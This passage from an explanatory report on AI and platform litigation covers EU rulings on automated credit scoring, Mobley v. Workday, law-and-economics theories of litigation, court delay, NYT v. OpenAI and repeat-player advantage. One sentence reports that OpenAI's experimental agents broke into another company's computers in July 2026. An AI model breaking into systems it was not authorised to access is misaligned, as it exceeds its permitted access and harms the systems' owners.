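In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it if producing the score did not count as a decision. The ruling puts the duties for automated decisions on the company that understands the system.

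The ruling left open how strongly a client must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. SCHUFA responded that its score matters to banks but is seldom decisive on its own. If that is true, many of its scores would fall outside Article 22. A court would have to look at what a bank's staff do, because a formal power to overrule the score makes little difference if they reject nearly everyone with a low one.

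A second case settled what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how they led to the result. Neither a formula nor a vague description is enough. The company could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If it believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a judge, who decides how much she can see.

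Modern AI makes this rule harder to obey. A traditional credit score adds up a few dozen factors, so its owner can say what each contributed. A company using a large neural network can calculate how different data would have changed the result, but that may not accurately show how the model reached its result. The Court did not say how accurate the explanation must be. Its ruling gives companies a strong reason to use simpler models for such decisions.

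In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This change would make automation easier to justify but would not remove the right to an explanation.

### Job applications in the United States

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's recruitment software. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests nobody had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday in California under federal laws against employment discrimination.

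Those laws bind employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. Like SCHUFA, it said that its customers made the decisions. But the laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be one, because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated the screening out of candidates to it. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants, which delegates no judgment to the software. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him proceed with the claim that the software had a disproportionate effect on protected groups.

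In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, because Workday had said in court papers that its customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. But Lin has not found that the software discriminates. Mobley must show that it disadvantages older applicants, and Workday can argue that its customers set up the tools in too many different ways for one case to cover them all.

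The European and American courts both refused to let a supplier shift all the responsibility to its customers, but the people affected have different ways to get information. A European can demand an explanation without suspecting discrimination. An American usually has to sue first and then seek the supplier's documents through discovery, which is realistic only with a lawyer who expects to be paid from a large award. But an explanation given to one European may look reasonable and still hide a pattern that appears only across thousands of applicants. Mobley's suit could expose such a pattern.

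Suppliers can act on these rulings now by testing whether their software affects groups differently, keeping the results, and recording why the system rejected someone. In the United States, suppliers still do not know how large a disparity will make them liable, or how responsibility is divided between them and employers. A court would have to settle those questions in a judgment on the evidence, because a settlement between the parties would leave them open.

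## Does litigation produce better rules?

Lawsuits are better at removing bad rules than at producing good ones. A good rule on online content or AI has at least five qualities:

- It is clear, so people can tell in advance what it requires.
- It targets the harm that prompted it.
- It restricts no more than it has to.
- It fits with other rules, so nobody has to break one to obey another.
- It lasts, so people can plan around it.

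A court can improve a rule in one way and make it worse in another. For example, reading a vague law narrowly stops it from restricting too much but leaves its wording unclear. Section 230, the American safe harbour, is fairly clear and has lasted thirty years, but it also protects platforms that ignore complaints.

Economists usually ask only whether a rule is efficient, meaning that it keeps the total cost of accidents, precautions and lawsuits as low as possible. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued that litigation moves the law towards efficient rules even if judges are not aiming for them.

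### Why bad rules might attract more lawsuits

The theory is about the common law, the rules that judges in countries like the US and the UK develop case by case on matters such as accidents and contracts. Parties settle most disputes, and a settlement leaves the law as it was. A rule can therefore change only if somebody goes to court over it. Rubin and Priest thought people had more reason to do that when the rule was bad.

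Suppose judges have made online marketplaces liable for fraud unless they check every advert by hand. The checks cost one marketplace $10 million a year and save its users $2 million. The marketplace could pay off a user who sues, but it would face the same cost next year, and users gain too little from the rule to pay the marketplace not to challenge it, so it will probably fight. If the checks cost $2 million and saved users $10 million, users would lose more than the marketplace would gain if the rule were overturned, and the two sides could more easily settle.

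This is Rubin's mechanism, explained in his survey of the field, *Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998). *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* (Miceli, 2008) points out that it works only if both sides expect more disputes of the same kind. When a user who has lost money once sues a marketplace, usually only the marketplace expects more such disputes. Priest's version avoids this problem because bad rules cause larger losses, and people with more at stake are more likely to go to trial, even if they never expect to be in court again.

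A simple model in Miceli (2010), *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, shows where this process leads. Suppose 50 states have a good rule and 50 have a bad one. Each year, someone litigates the bad rule in 20 percent of the states that have it, and the good rule in 5 percent of the states that have it. The judges can't tell which rule is better, so they switch rules in half of these cases.

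In the first year, ten courts hear cases about the bad rule and five of them replace it. Two or three courts hear cases about the good rule, and on average about one replaces it. The good rule therefore gains about four states. It keeps gaining until 80 states have it. At that point four courts a year hear cases about each rule, two switch in each direction, and the totals stop changing. If *b* is the yearly chance of litigation over the bad rule and *g* the chance for the good one, the good rule's long-run share is:

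*b* ÷ (*g* + *b*) = 0.20 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 80 percent

The good rule spreads to most of the country even though judges decide at random. But the bad rule never disappears, because judges sometimes bring it back. Strong respect for precedent slows this process but doesn't change the outcome.

Judges' preferences affect the good rule's final share. If judges choose the bad rule in 80 percent of the cases they hear, the good rule's share falls to 50 percent, so the bias cancels its entire advantage. If they choose the bad rule in 90 percent, the good rule's share falls to about 31 percent.

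The model also assumes that people litigate bad rules more often, which may be untrue. A rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause should prevent some accidents, but it also gives each victim more reason to sue. In Miceli's 2008 model, such a rule can be litigated more often than a rule of no liability, even if it prevents more harm. A rule that bars a claim gives injured people little reason to sue, so it may survive even if it leaves a lot of harm uncompensated.

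Losing a case can also strengthen a bad rule, as Kenneth Zeran's suit against AOL did. William Landes and Richard Posner raised this objection in 1979. It greatly weakens the theory, because a party that dislikes a rule must consider the risk that suing will entrench it. By 1998 Rubin had concluded that these models had failed to explain why the common law would be efficient, though they had drawn attention to litigants' motives.

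The theory is also hard to apply to internet and AI laws because when a court strikes down a statute, a legislature writes the replacement. The new law may be no better, as with Arkansas's age checks, so even a court that always recognised bad rules could not guarantee better ones.

### The cases that reach a judge

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argues that litigated disputes are also a poor sample of all disputes. In its model, two sides go to trial when they disagree enough about who will win. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000, and a trial would cost the two sides together $20,000 more than a settlement. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's estimate of that chance.

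Such a gap is much more likely in a close case. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee 2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff thinks the facts are exactly borderline and puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 percent. The defendant reads the facts slightly differently and puts it at 16 percent, so they go to trial. If both sides think the plaintiff's case is weak, the same difference in how they read the facts produces estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 percent, and they settle.

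Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions. That is their best-known claim, but Klerman and Lee find only modest evidence for it. The evidence that tried cases are unrepresentative is much stronger. A judge who sees mostly borderline disputes may write a rule that settles those disputes sensibly but works badly in the ordinary cases that never reach court.

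This kind of selection probably matters less in challenges to statutes, since a state cannot pay a trade association to accept a law the association considers unconstitutional. What judges see in those cases depends more on which laws the challengers choose to attack. In either kind of case, a party's win rate is weak evidence of the quality of all the rules it might have challenged.

### Judges who take sides

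*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) argues that biased judges can still improve the law on average. Its example is a series of lawsuits over dog bites. An owner ought to pay if the dog was off its leash and its aggression and the crowdedness of the place together made a bite likely enough. The first case is only about how aggressive the dog was, so the judge makes owners liable for dogs above a certain level of aggression. Later a gentle dog bites someone in a playground. The next judge must respect the earlier ruling but can add location to the test, which lawyers call distinguishing a precedent.

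If both judges are impartial and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, adding the extra fact reduces the share of situations the rule gets wrong from a quarter to an eighth. But a judge who strongly favours dog owners can use location mainly to excuse them. In the extreme case, the revised rule is still wrong in a quarter of situations, and every mistake benefits an owner.

Gennaioli and Shleifer show that these biases cancel out over many possible sequences of judges, while the benefit of the added facts remains. They name this result after Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge who wrote in 1921 that judges' eccentricities balance one another. Some disagreement helps, because a judge who dislikes a precedent has a reason to make the effort to refine it. But the law becomes fully efficient only if every judge is impartial, changing a precedent takes little effort, and the two kinds of mistake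 do equal harm.

The result depends on judges refining rules instead of replacing them. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer study courts that replace old rules, and find that the law then swings between different judges' preferences and rarely becomes efficient.

American law on platforms has examples of both patterns. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the suit over Snapchat's speed filter, the court refined how Section 230 applies by distinguishing harm caused by a user's post from harm caused by a feature the company had built. The Supreme Court's decisions on pornography look more like a swing, since it kept COPA blocked in 2004 but upheld the similar Texas law under a more lenient test in 2025.

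Biases also cancel out only if judges lean in different directions and later judges can revisit earlier rulings. If one party appoints most of a supreme court, the court's mistakes may favour the same side for decades. Lower courts can sometimes find that a ruling doesn't apply to the case before them, but they cannot overturn it.

### What AI lawsuits are about

Yu and Hutson tested how well American litigation covers the problems AI causes. They searched GovInfo, the federal government's online archive, for court opinions that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their first ten pages. Their final search, on 25 April 2026, produced 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

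The team developed its categories by reading five random batches of ten opinions. It then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to classify the rest, and two people checked a sample of 50. The model's classifications closely matched theirs on each dispute's subject, technology and parties.

| Subject | Opinions | Who most often sued whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | Not studied | A plaintiff suing United Airlines used AI to answer a motion |
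| Intellectual property | 135 | AI owners sued other AI owners (57) | WEX accused HP of infringing its trademark |
| Consumer protection | 86 | People affected by AI sued its users (48) or owners (46) | Robocalls imitated Joe Biden's voice |
| Data protection | 43 | People affected sued owners (26) | The dating app Bumble allegedly scanned faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | People affected sued owners (15) | Uber's software allegedly flagged a ride as high-risk, but Uber did not act |
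| Discrimination | 22 | People affected sued users (14) | A landlord allegedly hid Facebook housing adverts from people over 50 |
| Competition | 18 | AI owners sued users (9) | A start-up challenged a deal between makers of police body cameras |

The largest group of opinions concerns lawyers and litigants who use AI in court, often badly. Among the other 342 opinions, intellectual property is the most common subject, and many of those cases are ordinary commercial disputes over patents or trade secrets in which the product happens to contain AI. Individuals were plaintiffs in 150 opinions, 37 of them class actions, and most of the class actions relied on consumer protection law. Government bodies were plaintiffs in only 21 opinions.

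Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, as it stood in March 2026. The two differ a great deal:

- **Safety failures and limitations:** 261 incidents, about a quarter of the database, had no clear counterpart among the subjects of the opinions.
- **Large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence:** 84 incidents, also with no clear counterpart.
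- **Discrimination and unequal performance:** 147 incidents, about 15 percent, compared with 22 opinions, about 6 percent of those not about legal proceedings.
- **Intellectual property:** 135 opinions, while the nearest category in the database had two incidents.

This comparison is rough. The database counts reported incidents regardless of severity, and one coder matched its categories to the legal ones. A single lawsuit can also produce several opinions, while a case that settles early may produce none. The archive excludes state courts, where the Raine family and the eight states are suing OpenAI. The search also missed opinions that referred only to an "algorithm". These gaps could change the proportions but are unlikely to explain why copyright and patents take up so much of the courts' time and discrimination so little.

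A better explanation is that people sue where the law gives them a claim. Illinois lets individuals sue companies that collect their facial geometry without consent, and 23 of the 25 opinions on biometric systems raised privacy issues. No similar law gives someone a claim for seeing a thousand fake political posts. Negligence law generally requires actual harm, so it usually doesn't cover a dangerous system that has not yet hurt anyone. California is trying to avoid that requirement with its public nuisance claim over OpenAI's testing, but few private plaintiffs could bring such a suit.

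Other obstacles stop judges from examining harm that has already happened. Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to private arbitration. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over recommendations of content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never considered whether the algorithm had caused any harm. Constitutional claims of discrimination require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody can explain how the software reached its decision. Federal employment law lets workers sue over unjustified disparate effects without proving intent, as Derek Mobley is doing against Workday, so Yu and Hutson overstate the difficulty when they say that this law often requires such proof too.

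Plaintiffs choose the claim that is easiest to prove, even if another matters more to them. It is often easier to show that a company took data without permission or made a false statement than to show what its model did to someone. This rewards companies for describing their products carefully, whether or not the products become safer. Courts can therefore correct AI rules where the harm is modest and the claim is strong, while leaving worse problems alone.

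The pattern outside the United States is partly similar. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) describes AI on Trial, a collection of 500 cases from 39 countries and other jurisdictions. The collection includes rulings by courts, tribunals and regulators, but only in cases where AI played a direct or significant part. The largest categories were the legal profession (92 cases), intellectual property (56) and the use of AI by public authorities (49).

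In both collections, the most common subject is AI in legal work. Assunção counted three such cases in 2021, 32 in 2024 and 28 in the first months of 2025. In one case, a Brazilian lawyer cited 43 invented precedents. Judges are unusually well placed to deal with fake citations because they can spot them themselves, punish the lawyer and act without waiting for a victim to sue.

In cases against public authorities, courts can review a government's use of AI without settling much about it. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a visa objected to Chinook, a tool that helps immigration officers process applications. The court upheld the process because an officer had made the final decision. It is hard to tell how much having an officer decide protects applicants when the officer relies on what the software presents.

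### Where courts do well and badly

Courts test claims that legislators often have to take on trust. In its California case, xAI failed to show that its training data were especially sensitive. A company can make the same claim to a legislator in a private meeting without the other side hearing it. Judges must also usually give reasons, so a legislature whose law loses in court can see which part to change.

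Concrete facts also help courts make better rules. In the Bits of Freedom case, the Dutch judge could look at how Meta's apps behaved, while the legislators who wrote the DSA could not foresee every way a company might design a menu of feeds.

In the United States, discovery can reveal internal documents that no regulator has seen. It typically cost defendants 3.3 percent of the amount at stake and plaintiffs 1.6 percent, according to a 2009 Federal Judicial Center study cited by Jotwell, an American legal review site, though companies often complain about the cost. AI cases may cost more, since they can involve huge datasets and require experts to examine a model.

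The public does not always benefit from these documents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that many disputes over access to evidence appear only in interim orders that are poorly indexed and hard to find in court files. Most AI cases have also not reached a final judgment, so a legislator trying to learn from them may find many accusations, a few early rulings and very little tested evidence.

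Judges decide one dispute at a time, so they usually answer only the questions the parties raise. *Bartz v. Anthropic* therefore left open whether a model may reproduce books for its users. A legislature could have dealt with training, piracy and reproduction together. Waiting for the right facts avoids premature rules, but it can leave an industry without an answer for years.

Courts also have limited technical expertise. Of the 342 opinions that Yu and Hutson examined for technology, 136 described the system only as AI. This may not matter in a contract dispute, but a judge who has to decide whether a model contains a copy of a song needs to know how the model works. Outside experts can help, although the two advising the Delhi High Court in ANI's case against OpenAI disagreed with each other. Even with good advice, a court could not set up a permanent programme for testing models before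 release.

A court's remedies can be crude. It may have to either enforce a clause or block it, even when the best solution would be a different clause with a longer deadline or an exemption for small firms. Judges can narrow a law or delay the effect of a ruling, as the EU's General Court did with the Commission's fee decisions, but they usually cannot write the missing provision.

Old legal categories can make rulings more predictable, because lawyers know how courts have applied them. In *AI Regulation Report*, Chelle and Ahmad (2026), two undergraduates at the University of Florida, find that American courts have been more consistent on discrimination than on speech, privacy and authorship, where AI fits existing doctrines less well. Their sample is small and relies on prominent cases. But if they are right, the law is relatively clear on AI discrimination, an area that produces few lawsuits.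 A rejected applicant may have a valid claim but never learn that software made the decision.

These strengths and weaknesses appear together in four outcomes from India, the EU and the United States:

- In *Shreya Singhal*, India's Supreme Court used concrete arrests to expose the vagueness of Section 66A, but it left the procedure for government takedown notices so unclear that officials could later build the Sahyog portal on it.
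- In *Poland v. Parliament*, the EU's Court of Justice avoided an all-or-nothing result by keeping the copyright rules and enforcing their safeguards, but it left platforms to work out whether any filter could reliably recognise lawful uploads.
- In *Zeran*, an American court gave clear reasons for protecting online services from impossible moderation duties, but its ruling on message-board posts became a precedent for disputes over recommendation algorithms that the judges had never considered.
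- In Colorado, the new AI law is clearer and easier to defend than the old one, but legislators removed the duties to prevent discrimination before any judge had tested the arguments or evidence against them.

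## Are courts fast enough for AI?

Courts can block a rule within days but often take years to decide whether it is valid. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time. The table compares ten well-known disputes, with the time since filing in brackets.

| Dispute | Rule or conduct began | Filed | First order with practical effect | Final or latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
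| Section 66A (India) | October 2009 | November 2012 | May 2013: arrests need a senior officer's approval (under 6 months) | March 2015: struck down (2 years 4 months) |
| Fact-check unit (India) | April 2023 | April 2023 | March 2024: suspended (11 months) | September 2024: struck down (17 months) |
| Sahyog portal (India) | 2024 | March 2025 | None for X | September 2025: X lost (6 months); appeal paused in July 2026 |
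| Reno v. ACLU (US) | 8 February 1996 | Same day | 15 February 1996: partly blocked (1 week) | June 1997: struck down (nearly 17 months) |
| Child Online Protection Act (US) | October 1998 | October 1998 | November 1998: temporarily blocked (4 weeks) | January 2009: blocked for good (10 years 3 months) |
| xAI v. Weiser (Colorado) | Signed May 2024 | 9 April 2026 | 27 April 2026: enforcement suspended (18 days) | No ruling on validity; law repealed 14 May 2026 (5 weeks) |
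| xAI v. Ellison (Minnesota) | Signed May 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 2 October 2026: enforcement suspended (67 days) | Appeal pending |
| New York Times v. OpenAI (US) | ChatGPT released November 2022 | 27 December 2023 | None on training | April 2025: main claims proceed (15 months); no fair use ruling after 35 months |
| Zalando v. Commission (EU) | April 2023 | June 2023 | None | September 2025: Zalando lost (26 months); appeal pending |
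| Bits of Freedom v. Meta (Netherlands) | In dispute by April 2025 | September 2025 | 2 October 2025: Meta must change its feeds (under 5 weeks) | March 2026: Meta lost on appeal (about 6 months); further appeal pending |

In four of the ten disputes, a court issued an order with practical effect within five weeks. A judge can give such an order quickly because it only settles what happens until the case is decided. A final ruling takes longer because it needs evidence, full argument and usually at least one appeal. In the four disputes where judges threw out the rule for good, doing so took between about 17 months and ten years.

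X, Zalando and the *New York Times* got no early order to stop what they were challenging, so while their cases continued, Indian officials kept sending takedown notices, Zalando had to obey the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI kept training models. The table also leaves out the time before a case is filed and after it is decided. Section 66A had been in force for three years before Shreya Singhal challenged it, and police were still using it years after she won.

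### Average case lengths

The EU's General Court took an average of 16 months to close a case in 2025, down from 18.5 the year before, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). Appeals to the Court of Justice took another 15.1 months on average, so a company that loses and appeals can expect to wait about two and a half years in all. Preliminary references took an average of 16.9 months, not counting the case's time in the national court.

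Cases about digital rules may be slower than average. Zalando waited 26 months for its first judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026) lists 21 new cases on digital markets and services between 2023 and 2025. The General Court had closed five of them by the end of 2025, partly because seven were filed only that year. But more than a quarter of the cases the General Court closes concern intellectual property, mostly trade marks, and these are usually simpler than a dispute over how to count a website's users.

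India's official figures cover the backlog rather than the average case. In July 2026 the government told parliament that 56.4 million cases were pending across the country. More than 96,000 were in the Supreme Court, and over 10,000 of those had waited more than ten years (Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026)). The wait had passed 20 years in 558 cases, according to Bar & Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. A shortage of judges is one cause. A third of High Court posts were vacant in early 2025, though Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India* cautions that more judges would not guarantee faster decisions.

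These numbers overstate how long a typical Indian case takes, because quick cases drop out of the count. Courts can also hear prominent cases sooner. The Karnataka High Court decided X's petition against Sahyog in about six months, which is faster than the EU average. X's appeal has already taken longer than that.

### Litigants and delay

According to AI Challenge Watch, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union sued over the Communications Decency Act the day President Clinton signed it, and a court partly blocked the law within a week.

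Frank also had evidence of how much damage even a short pause in the ban could do. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes Frank's summary of a study of a one-click AI image editor on a social media site. In the tool's first 11 days, users made about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including roughly 23,000 of children. No court can keep up with that, so a judge mainly has to choose who bears the risk while the case continues.

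xAI appealed on the day it lost and disputed that it had been slow. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the ban for the time being, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The ban had been in force for two months. The order was a single sentence without reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) points out. It came quickly, but a legislator in another state cannot learn from it what was wrong with Minnesota's law, or whether anything was.

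The parties sometimes prefer to wait. Minnesota had asked Frank to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the ban was constitutional. In late August, the state and xAI jointly asked him to postpone considering that request until he had ruled on the injunction, and he agreed. The constitutional question is still open.

### The New York Times case

The newspaper's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft has been mostly a fight over evidence.

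- **December 2023:** The *Times* sues.
- **April 2025:** Judge Sidney Stein lets its main claims proceed. A dozen similar cases end up together in his court in Manhattan.
- **May 2025:** The *Times* demands 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, by OpenAI's account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.
- **January 2026:** After months of argument about users' privacy, OpenAI has to produce 20 million of them (Law360).
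- **March 2026:** A magistrate judge orders OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chatbot outputs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).
- **July 2026:** The publishers ask the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026)).
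- **September 2026:** Both sides ask Stein to decide the main questions without a trial.
- **November 2026:** Stein accepts 56 briefs from outsiders, including film stars, librarians and members of Congress (Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

Stein may rule in the next few months, and any trial would probably take place in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

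### Does delay decide who wins?

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in May 2026 that slow courts had already tilted these cases towards AI developers. The main legal questions, such as whether training on copyrighted text is lawful, were obvious by the end of 2022. Copyright owners filed 105 suits, by one count, but the courts did not settle the questions. Meanwhile, companies built an industry on the assumption that training was lawful. Because fair use law lets judges decide either way, they will hesitate to give an answer that could wreck a large part of the economy.

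Wilf-Townsend's figures show how quickly the stakes grew. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. The amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year would rank 25th among national economies, between Sweden and Argentina. In the first months of the year, the docket (the court's numbered list of filings and orders) in the *Times* case went from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, and by 4 September it had reached entry 1,496. Wilf-Townsend tends to hope that judges will find training lawful, so he is not complaining on behalf of the losing side.

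OpenAI's own arguments support him. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company tells Stein that over a billion people use its models, to argue that the copying served the public. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users shortly before the *Times* sued, so the argument would have been much weaker then. The Justice Department has also filed a brief supporting OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers.

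Some late rulings have still been expensive. Judge William Alsup's decision on pirated books led Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, and a New Mexico judge ordered Meta, a far more established business, to pay $25 billion. Wilf-Townsend replies that Alsup ruled on the narrow ground of piracy and avoided finding that training itself was illegal. The payment also equalled only about two months of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reached by the end of 2025. Judges seem willing to make an established industry pay large sums, which is much less drastic than ordering it to stop.

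Delay does not always lead courts to accept established practices. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive on storing communications records eight years after it became law, when telecoms companies across Europe had already built systems to comply. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in 2025, when the AI industry was already huge, that training without permission would often be illegal, although he ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. It is also hard to show that delay caused the developers' wins, because there is no early decision on the same facts to compare with Judge Alsup's. He may have considered training lawful on its merits and might have ruled the same way in 2023.

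Delay can restrict AI too, as Wilf-Townsend accepts. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic tool to hospitals may hold back because nobody knows who would be liable for a mistake. If Anthropic had not won a quick injunction against the Defense Department, it might have carried the supply chain label for years. xAI has had to comply with California's law on training data since January 2026 while it argues that the law is invalid. Delay generally helps whichever side can carry on as it wishes until the ruling. That is usually the developer in copyright cases and the government in challenges to a law already in force, unless the challenger gets an injunction.

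### The case for waiting

A judge who waits can rule on evidence instead of predictions. When the *Times* sued, nobody outside OpenAI could measure how often ChatGPT repeated newspaper articles word for word, so a ruling in early 2024 would have had to rely on the disputed examples in the newspaper's complaint. OpenAI says that its expert has now searched 20 million real conversations and found 24 instances, a rate of 0.00012 percent, and that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. Some of those experts also used more than 250 million prompts to try to make the models reproduce articles, and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works.

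These are one party's figures, and the rate may have been higher before OpenAI installed a filter against repetition, which is presumably why the publishers wanted the older outputs. The publishers also argue that they can win without many word-for-word copies. They say OpenAI copied whole articles, both to train models and to look up answers for users, and that this copying served the newspapers' own purpose of delivering news to readers (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). Years of discovery have narrowed the dispute about what ChatGPT does but have done little to resolve what the law allows.

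Early rulings can also set rules for systems that are soon replaced. When the *Times* sued, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 professions, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched or beat human professionals in about 12 percent of tasks. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did so in about 71 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into another company's computers. If a judge had set detailed duties for chatbots in 2024, those duties would probably have barely applied to software that acts on its own.

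This is a good reason for courts to move slowly on rules that depend on what a system can do. It is a weaker reason to delay rulings on training, because developers still copy text to train models, as they did in 2023. Waiting can also leave courts with outdated evidence. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Child Online Protection Act in 2004, the trial judge's findings about internet technology were five years old. The justices sent the case back, partly so that the parties could update those findings, and the litigation lasted almost five more years.

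### Ways to speed things up

Legislators can write a faster route for court challenges into a law. Under the Communications Decency Act, challenges went to a special three-judge court and then straight to the Supreme Court, and the case ended in less than 17 months. The challenge to the Child Online Protection Act, a law on a similar subject, had the same lead challenger but no such route, and it took more than ten years. The comparison is imperfect because the second law was more carefully drafted and harder to judge. A direct appeal also deprives the Supreme Court of other judges' reasoning, and the Court could not handle many such appeals. But a state or Congress could reasonably reserve the faster route for AI laws that affect a whole industry.

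Judges can also decide pure questions of law first. For example, whether an Indian official must use Section 69A to demand a removal depends on what the statute means, so judges don't need evidence about X to answer it. American judges can already let a party appeal on an important legal question before the rest of the case is finished, and they could do this more often for questions such as whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. Early appeals would help less with fair use, which depends partly on evidence of harm to the market. For cases like that, Wilf-Townsend wants judges to ask whether another year of discovery is worth the delay.

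He also recommends relying less on private lawsuits to set basic rules. One alternative is a clear safe harbour, such as a law that protects a hospital from liability for using a diagnostic tool if independent auditors have tested the tool and a doctor reviews each result. The hospital would then know whether it was protected without waiting for someone to sue. But the conditions have to be precise. India's safe harbour for platforms depends on a "notification" from the government, and after more than a decade of litigation the courts have still not settled what counts as one.

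Agencies can write and revise rules faster than courts can settle cases. Colorado's attorney general had about seven and a half months to turn the state's new AI law into detailed regulations. Within a month of the Sahyog judgment, India's government changed who could send takedown notices, and a few months later it cut the time for obeying them to three hours. The three-hour deadline also shows the danger of speed, because officials can enforce it, even against lawful political posts, while the challenges to Sahyog are pending. Faster rulemaking works best where a court can suspend a bad rule before it does much harm, as India's Supreme Court did a day after the government set up the fact-check unit.

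## Do well-funded litigants get the rules they want?

Well-funded litigants win somewhat more often than their opponents, and they have more say over which disputes judges decide. The usual explanation comes from the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, whose *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides litigants into "one-shotters", who seldom go to court, and "repeat players", who fight many similar cases.

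Someone injured in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. The injured person needs the money and has little reason to care how the case affects later ones. The insurer can absorb the loss of any single claim, so it can consider how a ruling would affect thousands of others. It can settle a case that might produce a damaging precedent and fight one with helpful facts. Galanter expected precedents to come to favour repeat players in this way, even if judges treated everyone alike.

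One of his examples is a series of lawsuits between American car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would also guide courts in later cases. So manufacturers could fight the dealers who had weak facts and settle with those who had strong ones.

Repeat players can also pay to make a favourable ruling take effect, which one-shotters often cannot do. Galanter cites a survey in which almost a third of the consumers who had won in New York City's small claims court could not collect their money. Indians charged under Section 66A after it was struck down had a similar problem, since each needed a lawyer.

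The theory is more than a claim that the rich win. Galanter points out that a destitute alcoholic whom the police keep arresting has plenty of experience of courts but gets little from it. One-shotters also have an advantage, because they will not meet the same opponent again and can fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisals.

### Do repeat players win more often?

*Do the Haves Come Out Ahead* (Wheeler and colleagues, 1987) tested the theory on decisions of 16 American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties consistently did better against weaker ones, but their advantage averaged only 5 percent, according to *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time*, a later study of the federal appeals courts. Governments had the most consistent success.

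Better lawyers explain part of the difference. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer and Songer combined case statistics with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers help them win, after allowing for judges' ideology. The US government gained the most.

Chen, Huang and Lin found in *Party Capability versus Court Preference* that higher-status parties in Taiwan's Supreme Court had stronger legal teams and won more often. The court's choice of which appeals to hear also helped those parties.

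These studies mostly count wins, which are only part of Galanter's subject. If a company settles its nine most dangerous cases and wins the tenth, the count includes one win and none of the rulings the company avoided. The count also gives *Zeran v. AOL*, which protected American platforms for decades, the same weight as a dispute over an unpaid bill. The 5 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about how much rich litigants influence the rules, though it is reasonable evidence that they do not win everything.

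### How one case can move a rule

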